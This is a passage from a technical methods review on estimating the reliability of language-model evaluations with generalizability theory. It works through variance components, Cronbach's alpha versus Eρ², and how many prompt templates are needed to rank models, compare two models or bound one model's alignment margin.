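In the invented example with one template and 100 items, the models' scores on each item have a variance of 1.0 + 0.6 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 6.6, which sums to 660 over the items. The total score has a variance of 16,500, so alpha is 0.97, while Eρ² for the same data is 0.61. Alpha is higher because the model×template effect shifts a model's margins in the same direction on every item within a single template, so alpha counts it as a real property of the model.

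Split-half reliability has the same gap. The researcher divides the items into two halves, correlates the models' scores on them, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of the full test. For a test $K$ times as long as one with reliability $\rho$, the formula gives

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

In the example, the two 50-item halves correlate at 0.94, which the formula converts to a reliability of 0.97 for all 100 items. Since both halves use the same template, the template's effect again counts as agreement between them.

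The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from the objects of measurement. It has several forms, including Eρ². The usual form handles one facet at a time. For example, a researcher could give all the models the same 100 items in several templates and calculate how well single templates agree. The result would account for the template effect, but not for the chance that other items would have ranked the models differently.

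| Measure in the invented example | What varies | What it leaves out | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same log-probability measurement | Nothing | Templates and items | 1.00 |
| Cronbach's alpha | Items | Templates | 0.97 |
| Split-half with Spearman–Brown | Items | Templates | 0.97 |
| Intraclass correlation between templates | Templates | Items | 0.62 |
| Eρ² | Templates and items | Neither | 0.61 |

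The intraclass correlation is close to Eρ² here only because the test has 100 items, which leaves little error from the choice of items. With five items, the two coefficients would be further apart.

Spearman–Brown is especially misleading for planning. If a researcher started from the correct Eρ² of 0.61 and used the formula to predict the effect of ten times as many items, it would give 0.94 instead of the actual 0.62. The formula assumes that all error shrinks as the test gets longer, but adding items doesn't reduce the model×template error. In a milder example from Brennan, three essay prompts and two graders give a coefficient of 0.74. Doubling the prompts raises it to 0.82, but Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85 because it wrongly shrinks the graders' share of the error too.

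The gap was large in Lin's study, which used real token probabilities. Alpha across the eight symptoms had a median of 0.91, but Eρ² was 0.37 and Φ was 0.11 for scores from one model, one wording and one answer format, averaged over two versions of the transcript. One explanation Lin offers is that a model can rate all eight symptoms from a single overall impression of a patient, which makes its ratings consistent even if another model would form a different impression.

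### Agreement between runs in a tutorial

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial from applied linguistics, uses simulated data to work through a similar gap between repeated runs and other configurations. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write a request to a professor for more time. Three language models grade each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same grading instructions, with five runs of every combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The ratings represent sampled grades, not log-probabilities. The object of measurement is the learner's request, so the models are a facet.

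For a single model and wording, the agreement between the five runs was typically 0.93, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a different coefficient from Cronbach's. Many papers would stop there and call the ratings highly reliable. Kishore went on to estimate the components:

| Component | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Wordings | 0.053 | 0.016 to 0.996 |
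| Models | 0.077 | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Requests × wordings | 0.052 | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Requests × models | 0.154 | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Wordings × models | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Requests × wordings × models | 0.072 | 0.064 to 0.083 |
| Runs and remaining noise | 0.108 | 0.104 to 0.112 |

When the model and wording stay the same, only the last component makes runs disagree. The three interactions with requests repeat in every run, so they count as real differences between requests:

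$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.93$$

If other wordings and models are also acceptable, those interactions count as error. The numerator falls to 1.089, the denominator stays the same, and Eρ² is 0.74. Φ is lower, at 0.67, because it also counts as error the tendency of some models and wordings to give higher grades overall. Averaging five runs raises Eρ² only to 0.78.

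### Estimating the components

Nobody observes the effects directly, so a G-study has to infer their variances from the scores. The classical method is analysis of variance. It calculates a mean square for each effect, which measures how far the relevant averages spread out. The mean square for models, for example, is $n_t n_i$ times the variance of the models' averages. Those averages also contain interactions, so the researcher subtracts the interactions' contribution:

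$$\hat{\sigma}^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mt} - MS_{mi} + MS_{mti}}{n_t n_i}$$

The last term goes back in because the two subtractions remove the residual twice.

Subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. This usually happens when the true component is small or the study has few levels of a facet. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero. Lin kept them while calculating the other components and replaced them only in the final results. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, also reports them as zero, but warns that a zero means the design couldn't separate the effect from noise, not that the effect is absent. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by allowing only positive variances.

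Most recent studies use a mixed model instead. It treats each kind of effect as random draws from a normal distribution and finds the variances that best explain the scores, usually with a method called restricted maximum likelihood. With the lme4 package for the programming language R, the model for the margins takes a few lines:

```
lmer(margin ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|template) + (1|item)
     + (1|model:template) + (1|model:item)
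     + (1|template:item), data = scores)
```

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component, and the remaining variance is the residual. On Kishore's complete data, the mixed model gave the same components as analysis of variance to three decimal places. A mixed model also works when scores are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. Scores that are not missing at random are harder to handle, for example when an interface returns no probability for answers outside its top 20.

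The method can't make up for having too few templates. The template variance describes how much templates differ from one another, so thousands of items in four templates still provide only four observations of it. Suppose a researcher could observe each template's effect without any other noise and estimated the variance at 0.3. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% intervals are:

| Number of templates | 95% interval for the template variance (squared nats) |
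|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 to 11.8 |
| 4 | 0.10 to 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.14 to 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.19 to 0.54 |

With four templates, the upper end of the interval is more than 40 times the lower end. If the other components keep their invented values, Φ for one template and 100 items could be from 0.17 to 0.56. Kishore's interval for the four wordings is similarly wide, from 0.016 to 0.996.

Having few templates affects Eρ² less, because it uses the model×template component and not the template component. Ten models in four templates provide 27 independent comparisons for estimating that interaction, so an estimate of 0.6 would have an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.1. Kishore's intervals show the same pattern, with the one for requests × wordings running only from 0.041 to 0.068. A G-study with few templates can therefore be useful for rankings while leaving the level of the scores very uncertain. Even the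 narrower interval is valid only if the four templates are typical of all the acceptable ones.

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel. They describe simulations in which estimates of the facets' variances became stable only when each facet had at least eight levels. In Messing's simulations with about three prompt versions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80 to 90% of the time. Messing's remedy was a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new datasets from the fitted model and uses the spread of their results as the interval.

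### Fixed and random facets

So far, the template has been a random facet, meaning that the templates in the study stand for a larger universe and the researcher wants to generalize to the rest of it. A facet is fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the levels in the study.

When a researcher fixes a facet, its interaction with the object of measurement counts as part of the real differences instead of as error. If the researcher in the invented example fixes the single template, the coefficient for 100 items becomes (1.0 + 0.6) / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.05), or 0.97, which is the same as Cronbach's alpha. This coefficient is correct for the claim that these models rank this way in this template. Most papers seem to mean that the models rank this way when someone asks the question in an acceptable form, and the correct coefficient for that claim is 0.61.

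In Kishore's tutorial, treating the three models as fixed raises Eρ² from 0.93 to 0.98 and Φ from 0.90 to 0.96 for scores averaged over all four wordings and all three models. The scores then describe only the responses of those three models and can't be generalized to other capable models.

A facet with only two levels is awkward to treat as either random or fixed. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay grading, had two essays from each candidate. Treating essay position as random meant estimating its variance from a single comparison. The study also reports results with position fixed, which counts the interaction between candidate and essay as part of the real differences between candidates. Under that treatment, the main coefficients are lower bounds.

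Brennan points out that if every facet is fixed, all the error variances are zero by definition, because a repeat of the study would use the same conditions. A log-probability study with one template and one set of items is perfectly reliable in this sense, but that reliability doesn't show whether its results would hold for any other template or item.

Another objection to treating templates as random is that researchers write a few that seem sensible instead of drawing them at random from a list of every acceptable template. The psychologist Jane Loevinger made this objection to test theory in 1965, arguing that experts nearly always select test items and that a full list of possible items doesn't exist. Shavelson and Webb reply with the idea of exchangeability, under which a facet can count as random if the researcher would be willing to swap the levels in the study for others not in it.

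That standard is reasonable, but some studies would fail it. For example, Tice and colleagues selected prompts partly for their weak letter preference, so those prompts aren't exchangeable with the ones they left out.

### What the coefficients leave out

Eρ² and Φ compare error with the differences between models, so they fall when the models are more alike, even if the measurement is just as precise. Suppose the invented models were versions of one model after slightly different training, and the variance between them was 0.1 instead of 1.0. With the same errors as before, Eρ² would drop from 0.61 to 0.13 for one template and 100 items, and from 0.92 to 0.55 for ten templates. Adding one extremely misaligned model to the comparison would raise Eρ². Researchers therefore can't use a coefficient from a broad set of models to justify using the same test on near-identical ones.

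*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of scaffold (the software that wraps a model and manages its prompts). The scores were proportions, not log-probabilities. The estimated variance between models was about 0.0007 (a standard deviation of under three percentage points), and the generalizability coefficient was 0.25. With so few models, the coefficient's 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking of models could be almost useless or fairly good.

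The coefficients also say nothing about a single model. With one model there are no differences to detect, and a researcher who wants to know whether its average margin is above zero should use a standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ti} + \sigma^2_{mti}}{n_t n_i}}$$

The components appear in pairs because, as Messing explains, data from one model can't separate a template's general effect from its effect specific to that model. For the invented components, the standard error with one template and 100 items is 1.00 nat. The usual calculation, which uses only the spread between items, gives 0.31 nat.

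If the model's average margin is +0.8 nats, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4, so the model looks clearly misaligned. The full interval, which also accounts for differences between templates, runs from −1.2 to 2.8. With ten templates, the full standard error falls to 0.39 and the interval narrows to between 0.0 and 1.6. Researchers can't calculate the full interval from a study with only one template, because its data don't show how templates differ. Messing found that on MMLU, scored by whether the chosen answer was right, the usual standard error was 57% too small.

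The size of each component also depends on the scale of the scores. In Messing's study of judges that classified answers as safe or unsafe, 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement between judges over particular items made up 44% of the variance in probabilities but 87% in log-odds. A study of win rates can therefore find a different Eρ² from a study of margins, even with the same log-probabilities. The variance model assumes that effects add up, which suits margins in nats better because log-odds can take any value, whereas probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.

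Rescaling scores can remove a variance component. Hung asked models about their preferences over outcomes such as shutdown, using five question formats that produced scores in different units. To combine the scores, Hung standardized them within each pairing of model and format, which gave every model the same average. The variance component for models is therefore zero, however much the models differ. The standardized scores can still show whether a model ranks the outcomes the same way in each format, but not whether one model scores higher than another overall.

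Finally, an error that every condition shares looks like a real difference. Kishore simulated grades in which the models rewarded longer requests more than the human graders did. Each standard deviation of extra length added 0.23 points to the gap between the models' grades and the human ones. This bias increased the variance between requests, which raised Eρ². Shared errors are likely in real models too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated transcripts of school mathematics lessons, and their written ratings agreed more with one another than with those of expert observers.

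## What published reliability studies have found

Most reliability studies of language models concern judged or written answers. A search found no full generalizability study (G-study) of an alignment score made from log-probabilities. Lin's study of depression ratings comes closest because it used token probabilities, but it measured differences among patients rather than among models. Two other studies apply older measures of reliability to log-probabilities, one for stereotypes and one for personality tests. Both examine differences within a single model, so neither shows whether such scores would rank models consistently.

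### Stereotypes in different words

Stepanova and colleagues, who score a stereotype by comparing two groups and two opposite traits, tested how much their scores depend on phrasing. They had two language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot". About ten per stereotype passed automatic checks.

The researchers then split each stereotype's paraphrases at random into two halves, averaged the scores within each half and ranked the stereotypes by strength. If phrasing made no difference, the two rankings would be identical. They used 200 random splits for each of nine models in four languages. These are the average rank correlations between the halves:

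| Language | Mutual information | Size of bias, average over groups | Size of bias, largest over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.680 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
| Spanish | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.662 |
| Russian | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.662 |
| Chinese | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.638 |
| All four | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.675 |

The last two columns ignore the direction of the bias and differ only in how they treat stereotypes with several contrasting groups.

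Each half contains about five paraphrases, so these correlations are between scores already averaged over several phrasings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.76 to 0.81 for the average over all ten paraphrases, but only 0.24 to 0.29 for a single phrasing. The formula suits this case because only the phrasing varies, but the estimates are rough because the number of paraphrases differs between stereotypes. They still suggest that a list of a model's strongest stereotypes, if each were measured with one sentence, would look quite different with other sentences.

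Keeping a paraphrase close to the original wording may not make the score change less. Stepanova and colleagues compared each paraphrase with its original on six measures of similarity, and the typical correlation between similarity and the change in score was between −0.05 and 0.01. A correlation near zero means only that similarity doesn't predict how much the score changes. They take this as a sign that the score is robust to surface differences, but the changes were large enough in the split-half test to reorder the stereotypes.

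Their analysis of variance uses 3,528 averaged scores, one for each combination of 98 stereotypes, nine models and four languages, so it does not separate out the effect of phrasing. The type of bias explains 10.4% of the variance, language 6.1% and model 4.4%. Interactions among the three explain another 14.5%, leaving a residual of 64.6%. That residual includes real differences between stereotypes of the same type, differences in how particular models respond to particular stereotypes, and any phrasing effects that remain after averaging, so it should not be read as noise or as the effect of wording.

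### Personality tests and what alpha counts as real

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models. The main questionnaire has 300 statements, 60 for each of five traits such as extraversion. The researchers presented each statement separately, so that a model's earlier answers could not influence its later ones, and ranked the possible ratings by log-probability.

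Cronbach's alpha depends on differences between respondents, and one model with one prompt is only one respondent. The researchers therefore created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five answer scales. The self-descriptions contain lines such as "I like to remodel homes", which give little information about personality.

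Alpha and two related measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, while alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, the base model of the same size. Other base models also scored poorly. Among instruction-tuned models of one family, alpha generally rose with size.

The high values do not show that the scores would survive a rewording, because alpha counts template effects as real differences. Here, two simulated respondents can share a self-description and differ only in the introduction or the answer scale. Suppose the variances for one trait were as follows:

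| Source | Invented variance (squared rating points) |
|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.10 |
| Wording (introduction and answer scale) | 0.20 |
| Self-description × wording | 0.10 |
| Everything else, averaged over 60 statements | 0.01 |

Alpha would be (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 0.41, or 0.98, because the statements agree very closely within each wording. But if a researcher scored the 50 self-descriptions with one wording and then with another, the two sets of scores would correlate at only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01), or 0.48, so the wordings would agree poorly about which self-description is the most extraverted.

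The published alphas do not show that this happened in Flan-PaLM. The researchers combined every self-description with every introduction and scale, and they released the responses, so a G-study could separate the sources of variance. In their comparison of two questionnaires, scores for the same trait correlated at an average of 0.90 in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. The same simulated respondents took both questionnaires, however, so a wording effect common to both would raise this correlation too.

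Alpha does detect one kind of wording effect. Personality questionnaires usually score some statements in reverse, so that agreeing with "I keep quiet" lowers the extraversion score. If a wording makes a model choose high numbers for everything, scores rise on the ordinary items and fall on the reversed ones, so the two groups become negatively correlated. This may explain the base model's negative alphas, since alpha falls below zero only when the average covariance between items is negative.

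### Judges of safety

The other studies in this section concern judged or written answers, so their percentages can't be carried over to log-probability margins.

Messing estimated variance components for AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 prompts, and removing three refusals left 141 answers. Three judges classified each answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the grading instruction and three temperature settings, with eight repeats, which produced 50,760 verdicts. The study reworded only the grading instruction and kept the answers fixed, so it can't show how the four models would have behaved with reworded test prompts.

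Messing reports two breakdowns of variance. One covers a single verdict and leaves out the judges' overall strictness, which Messing treats there as a fixed setting. The other covers the average over the whole study.

| Source of variance | Single verdict | Average over the study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | not counted | 43.8% |
| Judge × answer | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Answer, within a hazard category | 17.9% | 20.8% |
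| Judge × wording | at most 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Answer × wording | 4.0% | under 5% |
| Wording | at most 1.2% | under 0.5% |

The two figures of about 44% are different quantities. In a single verdict, the main problem is disagreement between judges about particular answers. Many of those disagreements cancel out over 141 answers, but a strict judge stays strict throughout, so differences in overall strictness matter most in the average. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the judge-related share of the average's variance stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible.

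The share for wording, below 0.5%, covers only the effect that a wording has on all three judges alike. Another 12.4% comes from wordings that make one judge stricter or more lenient than the others. A researcher who used a single judge would get both effects in the result and couldn't tell them apart.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of tests that language models grade, objects that Messing's analysis treats the item as the object of measurement, when people who use a benchmark usually want to compare systems. This choice affects the conclusion. Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the interaction between judges and tested models. If one judge favors Claude's answers, for instance, that preference falls in the judge × answer component, which the formulas shrink as the number of answers grows, even though a real preference for one model's answers would not shrink.

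### The same answers under two scoring methods

Messing also had three judges assess 150 answers about politics in two ways, with 54,000 calls for each. The judges rated how conservative each answer was from 1 to 5, and they compared answers in pairs.

| Source of variance | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Comparisons in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, within a topic | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judge × answer | 12.8% | 29.7% |
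| Judge | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Answer × wording | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

When judges rate answers, most of the variance comes from differences between the answers, but when they compare pairs, they seem to be doing different tasks from one another. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in 5 to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22 to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71%. Part of this is a preference for the second position, since the judges still chose the second answer 66% of the time when Messing balanced the order of the answers.

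Reliability also depends on what the judges are scoring. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the texts of the same calls on several qualities. Differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in a score on average, but 74% for sentiment. By the formula for the dependability coefficient (Φ), a quality with the average percentage would have a Φ of 0.34 when scored by one provider's model and 0.79 when the scores of all seven are averaged. For sentiment, the values would be 0.74 and 0.95. A researcher who checked reliability on sentiment and then used the same models to score another quality could badly overestimate the reliability of the new scores.

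Even low variance between models and prompts can be misleading. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, then broke down the error in the ratings by source, rather than the ratings themselves. They defined error as the squared difference between a model's standardized rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. The researchers suggest that the models share mistakes from similar training data. Noise in the measure of learning could also contribute, because each lesson has one learning figure, and any error in it affects the results for all 16 models. In either case, trying more templates and models would reveal only a small part of the error.

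### Five models and a safety ranking

*Safety Under Scaffolding* examined whether a combined safety score would rank models consistently. It tested six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, each through a direct connection and through three scaffolds. Software extracted some answers, and a judge graded others. Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy results, so the main analysis covers five models. That analysis gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

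The study collected 60,112 scored responses, but its estimate of the variance between models comes from only five averages, and one model accounts for nearly all of that variance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe responses 80.5% of the time, while the other four models ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. The variance of the five averages is about 29 squared percentage points, but only about 2.5 without Opus.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws five models at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient each time. About a third of these draws leave out Opus, and the remaining models hardly differ. Other draws include Opus two or three times. The study made 10,000 draws, but only 126 different combinations are possible, so more draws could not narrow the interval. Narrowing it would require more models, since adding questions would not help much.

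Reasonable changes to the analysis also move the estimate a long way:

| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy test | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before the study's data exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Six models, with a method that allows missing scores | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The facets in this analysis are scaffolds and tests, so the coefficient doesn't measure reliability across wordings. The interaction between model and test accounts for about 59% of the variance, so a model's rank depends heavily on which test is used. This could reflect poor measurement, or it could mean that bias, sycophancy and needless refusal are separate tendencies. If they are separate, averaging them produces an unreliable composite even if each test is sound.

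### Small percentages and large format effects

Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap in accuracy between two formats of the same task. In an analysis of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Messing attributes 0.5% of the variance to the prompt. Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the first is a difference in accuracy and the second is a share of variance.

Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to three models and compared their written answers with the answer key. Messing again gives two breakdowns, one for single answers with five prompts (in an appendix) and one for the average over all the questions with four of those prompts (in the main analysis).

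| Source of variance | Single answer, five prompts | Average over 200 questions, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 43.4% | 72.2% |
| Question × model | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| Subject area | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Model | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Prompt, prompt × model and prompt × question | 0.5%, 1.5% and 7.6% | 2.7% together |

Each answer is scored right or wrong, so single answers vary a lot, and a small share of that variance can still mean a large shift in accuracy. The total variance in the appendix is 0.144. The two components that make one model's accuracy vary across prompts, prompt and prompt × model, together make up 2.0% of it, or 0.0029. The square root is 0.054, so a model's accuracy with a given prompt typically differs from its average over prompts by about 5 percentage points.

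The formatting study's typical results were no larger than that. If format effects are normally distributed, the study's median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The 76-point gap was the largest found in a search for extreme results, whereas a variance component describes a typical prompt.

Averaging also changes which source of variance matters most. Over 200 questions, the question component falls from 43.4% to 0.22% (43.4 / 200) of the variance in a single answer. The prompt component stays at 0.5% if everyone uses the same prompt, so it goes from almost 90 times smaller than the question component to more than twice as large. For the same reason, larger samples were more misleading in Messing's simulation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With one judge and one wording,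 the usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time because they narrowed around a result specific to that judge and wording.

A large figure can also overstate how much wording affects overall accuracy. Messing cites *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) as finding that rewordings explain nearly half of the variance in models' performance. That study treats rewordings as nested within questions, so the share it attributes to wording includes the effects of particular rewordings on particular questions. These effects mostly cancel out in an average over many questions, so they matter much less for measuring a model's overall accuracy than for identifying which questions it gets wrong.

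### One faulty prompt

The comparison between 0.22% and 0.5% depends on the appendix's five prompts. One of them did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing's main analysis excludes that prompt.

With the remaining four prompts, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance in the average, compared with 72.2% for questions. Using one prompt instead of four would make the prompt terms about four times as large, but for these prompts and 200 questions, the choice of questions would still matter far more than the choice of prompt. Messing reports that including the fifth prompt and marking its cut-off responses as wrong would raise the prompt share to 70%.

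The applicable figure depends on whether the fifth prompt counts as acceptable. Messing requires acceptable prompts to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. Kishore similarly treats a paraphrase that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument. Leaving out the faulty fifth prompt is reasonable by either standard.

Such faults are harder to find in log-probability studies. Anyone reading a cut-off response can see the problem, but comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D produces an answer even when the template is faulty. Unless researchers check the option mass, faulty templates can stay in the data and inflate the template variance.

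### Wordings that never enter the study

Automatic paraphrasing, by contrast, probably makes template variance look too small, so Messing treats estimates based on it as a lower bound. A language model asked for a paraphrase tends to keep the structure and change a few words, and researchers often discard the paraphrases that differ most from the original.

Such a filter can remove many acceptable wordings. In the stereotype study, Stepanova and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if one program rated it similar enough to the original and another found no strong contradiction. To check these filters, they included ten rejected paraphrases per language in the set they gave to native speakers, who judged 33 of those 40 to have the same meaning as the original. Idioms are a particular problem because the contradiction program often processes them literally.

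It is hard to say how much the rejected paraphrases would have lowered the split-half correlations. Among the accepted paraphrases, similarity to the original hardly predicted the change in score, so the rejected ones may not have behaved very differently. But the accepted paraphrases varied little in similarity, and all of them named a group and then a trait. The correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 apply only to rewordings within that layout, because the test did not include questions, dialogues or multiple-choice items about the same stereotype.

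## How many prompt variations are enough

The number of templates a study needs depends on its claim. With the invented variance components from earlier and 100 items, a researcher needs three templates to rank varied models with a reliability of 0.8, six to show that two models differ if their measured averages are 1 nat apart, and nine to show that a model's margin is above zero if it averages +0.8 nats. Averaging over more templates doesn't help find the one that brings out a model's worst behavior.

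### Ranking models

For a ranking, the researcher chooses a target $R$ for the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) and solves its formula for the number of templates:

$$n_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{mt} + \sigma^2_{mti}/n_i}{\sigma^2_m \, (1-R)/R \; - \; \sigma^2_{mi}/n_i}$$

The numerator is the error that more templates can reduce. The denominator is the total error the target allows, minus the error that only more items can reduce. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of templates is enough.

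The table uses the invented components in two cases. The variance between models is 1.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which represents versions of one model that were trained slightly differently.

| Target Eρ² | Varied models, 100 items | Varied models, 1,000 items | Similar models, 100 items | Similar models, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 templates | 3 | 126 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 6 | impossible | 67 |
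| 0.95 | 20 | 12 | impossible | 185 |

A rule such as "use ten templates" would provide more than enough templates for the varied models at a target of 0.90, but far too few for the similar ones. Alignment researchers often compare similar models, so they will probably need the larger numbers of templates.

In an experiment with real models, the number of templates needed also depended on the claim. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, scored 15 open-weight models on the knowledge test MMLU with 100 templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall accuracy with every template, so any one of them would have been enough to identify the top model. But within a single subject, most models' accuracy differed by around 10 points between their best and worst templates. Claims about a model's score in law or chemistry would therefore need many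 more templates than a claim about which model is best overall.

### A number from real log-probabilities

The split-half test by Stepanova and colleagues provides enough data to work out a number for log-probability scores. Their halves of about five paraphrases correlated at 0.617, so by the Spearman–Brown formula a single paraphrase has a reliability of

$$\rho_1 = \frac{0.617}{5 - 4 \times 0.617} = 0.24$$

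The number of paraphrases for a target reliability $R$ is then

$$n = \frac{R \, (1 - \rho_1)}{\rho_1 \, (1 - R)}$$

which gives 13 paraphrases for a reliability of 0.8 and 28 for 0.9.

These numbers are approximate, partly because Spearman–Brown applies to ordinary correlations and 0.617 is a rank correlation. If the scores were normally distributed, converting it to an ordinary correlation would change the numbers only slightly, to 12 and 26. They depend more on how many paraphrases each half contained, which ranged from two to ten because Stepanova and colleagues kept every stereotype with at least four paraphrases. If the typical half had four, the numbers would be 10 and 23, and if it had six, they would be 15 and 34.

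The correlation also varied between languages, models and random splits, from 0.49 to 0.73. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 21 paraphrases based on the lowest value alone, or 8 based on the highest. Between one and two dozen paraphrases is a fair summary for this kind of score.

The measurements here are of stereotypes within one model. A study that ranks models by their average bias would need a different number of prompt variations, probably fewer if it covered many stereotypes, because the quirks of individual sentences would partly cancel out.

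### Stating one model's level

Suppose a researcher wants to report a single model's average margin to within $h$ nats, with 95% confidence. Solving the standard error from earlier for the number of templates gives

$$n_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{mt} + (\sigma^2_{ti} + \sigma^2_{mti})/n_i}{(h/1.96)^2 - (\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{mi})/n_i}$$

With the invented components and 100 items, five templates are enough for a margin of error of 1 nat. Halving the margin to 0.5 nats takes 185 templates, because variation among the items alone accounts for almost all of the permitted error. With 400 items, 19 templates are enough for the same 0.5-nat margin, and the total number of measurements falls from 18,500 to 7,600.

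The researcher could also restrict the claim to the 100 items in the test. The item and model×item variances then drop out of the formula, and 15 templates give a margin of error of 0.5 nats. This is legitimate if those scenarios matter in themselves, but it doesn't support a claim about misalignment in general.

Testing a model only on the original wording of a published test can overstate or understate its typical accuracy. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared the accuracy of seven small open-weight models on the original wording of eight tasks with their average accuracy over many rewordings. The two differed systematically in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by up to 15 points. The direction depended on the model. On a task about rhyming words, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while a Qwen and a Gemma model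 scored above theirs.

Jo and Wilson also prove that the number of rewordings needed per question is proportional to the variance they cause. If a newer model's scores have half the standard deviation across templates, about a quarter as many templates give the same precision.

For confidence intervals, they recommend a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions with all their rewordings. This works when each question has its own rewordings. When all the questions share the same templates, every draw contains the same template effects, so the researcher must also draw templates at random.

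### Detecting a difference between two models

When two models take the same items in the same templates, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2 \left( \frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mti}}{n_t n_i} \right)}$$

To detect a difference of $d$ nats, the researcher needs

$$n_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{mt} + \sigma^2_{mti}/n_i}{d^2/(2z^2) - \sigma^2_{mi}/n_i}$$

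where $z$ is 1.96 if a measured difference of exactly $d$ should just reach significance at the 95% level. In the invented example with 100 items:

| Templates | Standard error of the difference (nats) | Smallest significant difference (nats) | Chance of detecting a true difference of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.23 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 69% |
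| 15 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 81% |

Detecting a measured difference of 1 nat takes at least six templates. But a true difference of 1 nat will measure below 1 in about half of all studies, so six templates will detect it only about half the time. Using 2.80 for $z$ raises the chance of detection to 80%, the usual standard in planning studies, and requires 15 templates.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher already knows the variance components. If the researcher has to estimate the variance of template effects from the same few templates, the threshold for significance must be higher, and the study needs eight or nine templates instead of six.

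Both models must use the same templates. If each model had its own ten templates, the general effect of each template would no longer cancel out, and the standard error would rise from 0.41 to 0.48 nats.

### Finding the worst template

A safety researcher may want to know whether any reasonable wording makes the model favor a harmful answer, and an average margin can't show this. Suppose the invented model has an average margin of −1 nat, which favors the aligned answer, and its margins vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. Then about 15% of templates favor the misaligned answer. Averaging over more templates estimates the average more precisely but doesn't reveal that 15%.

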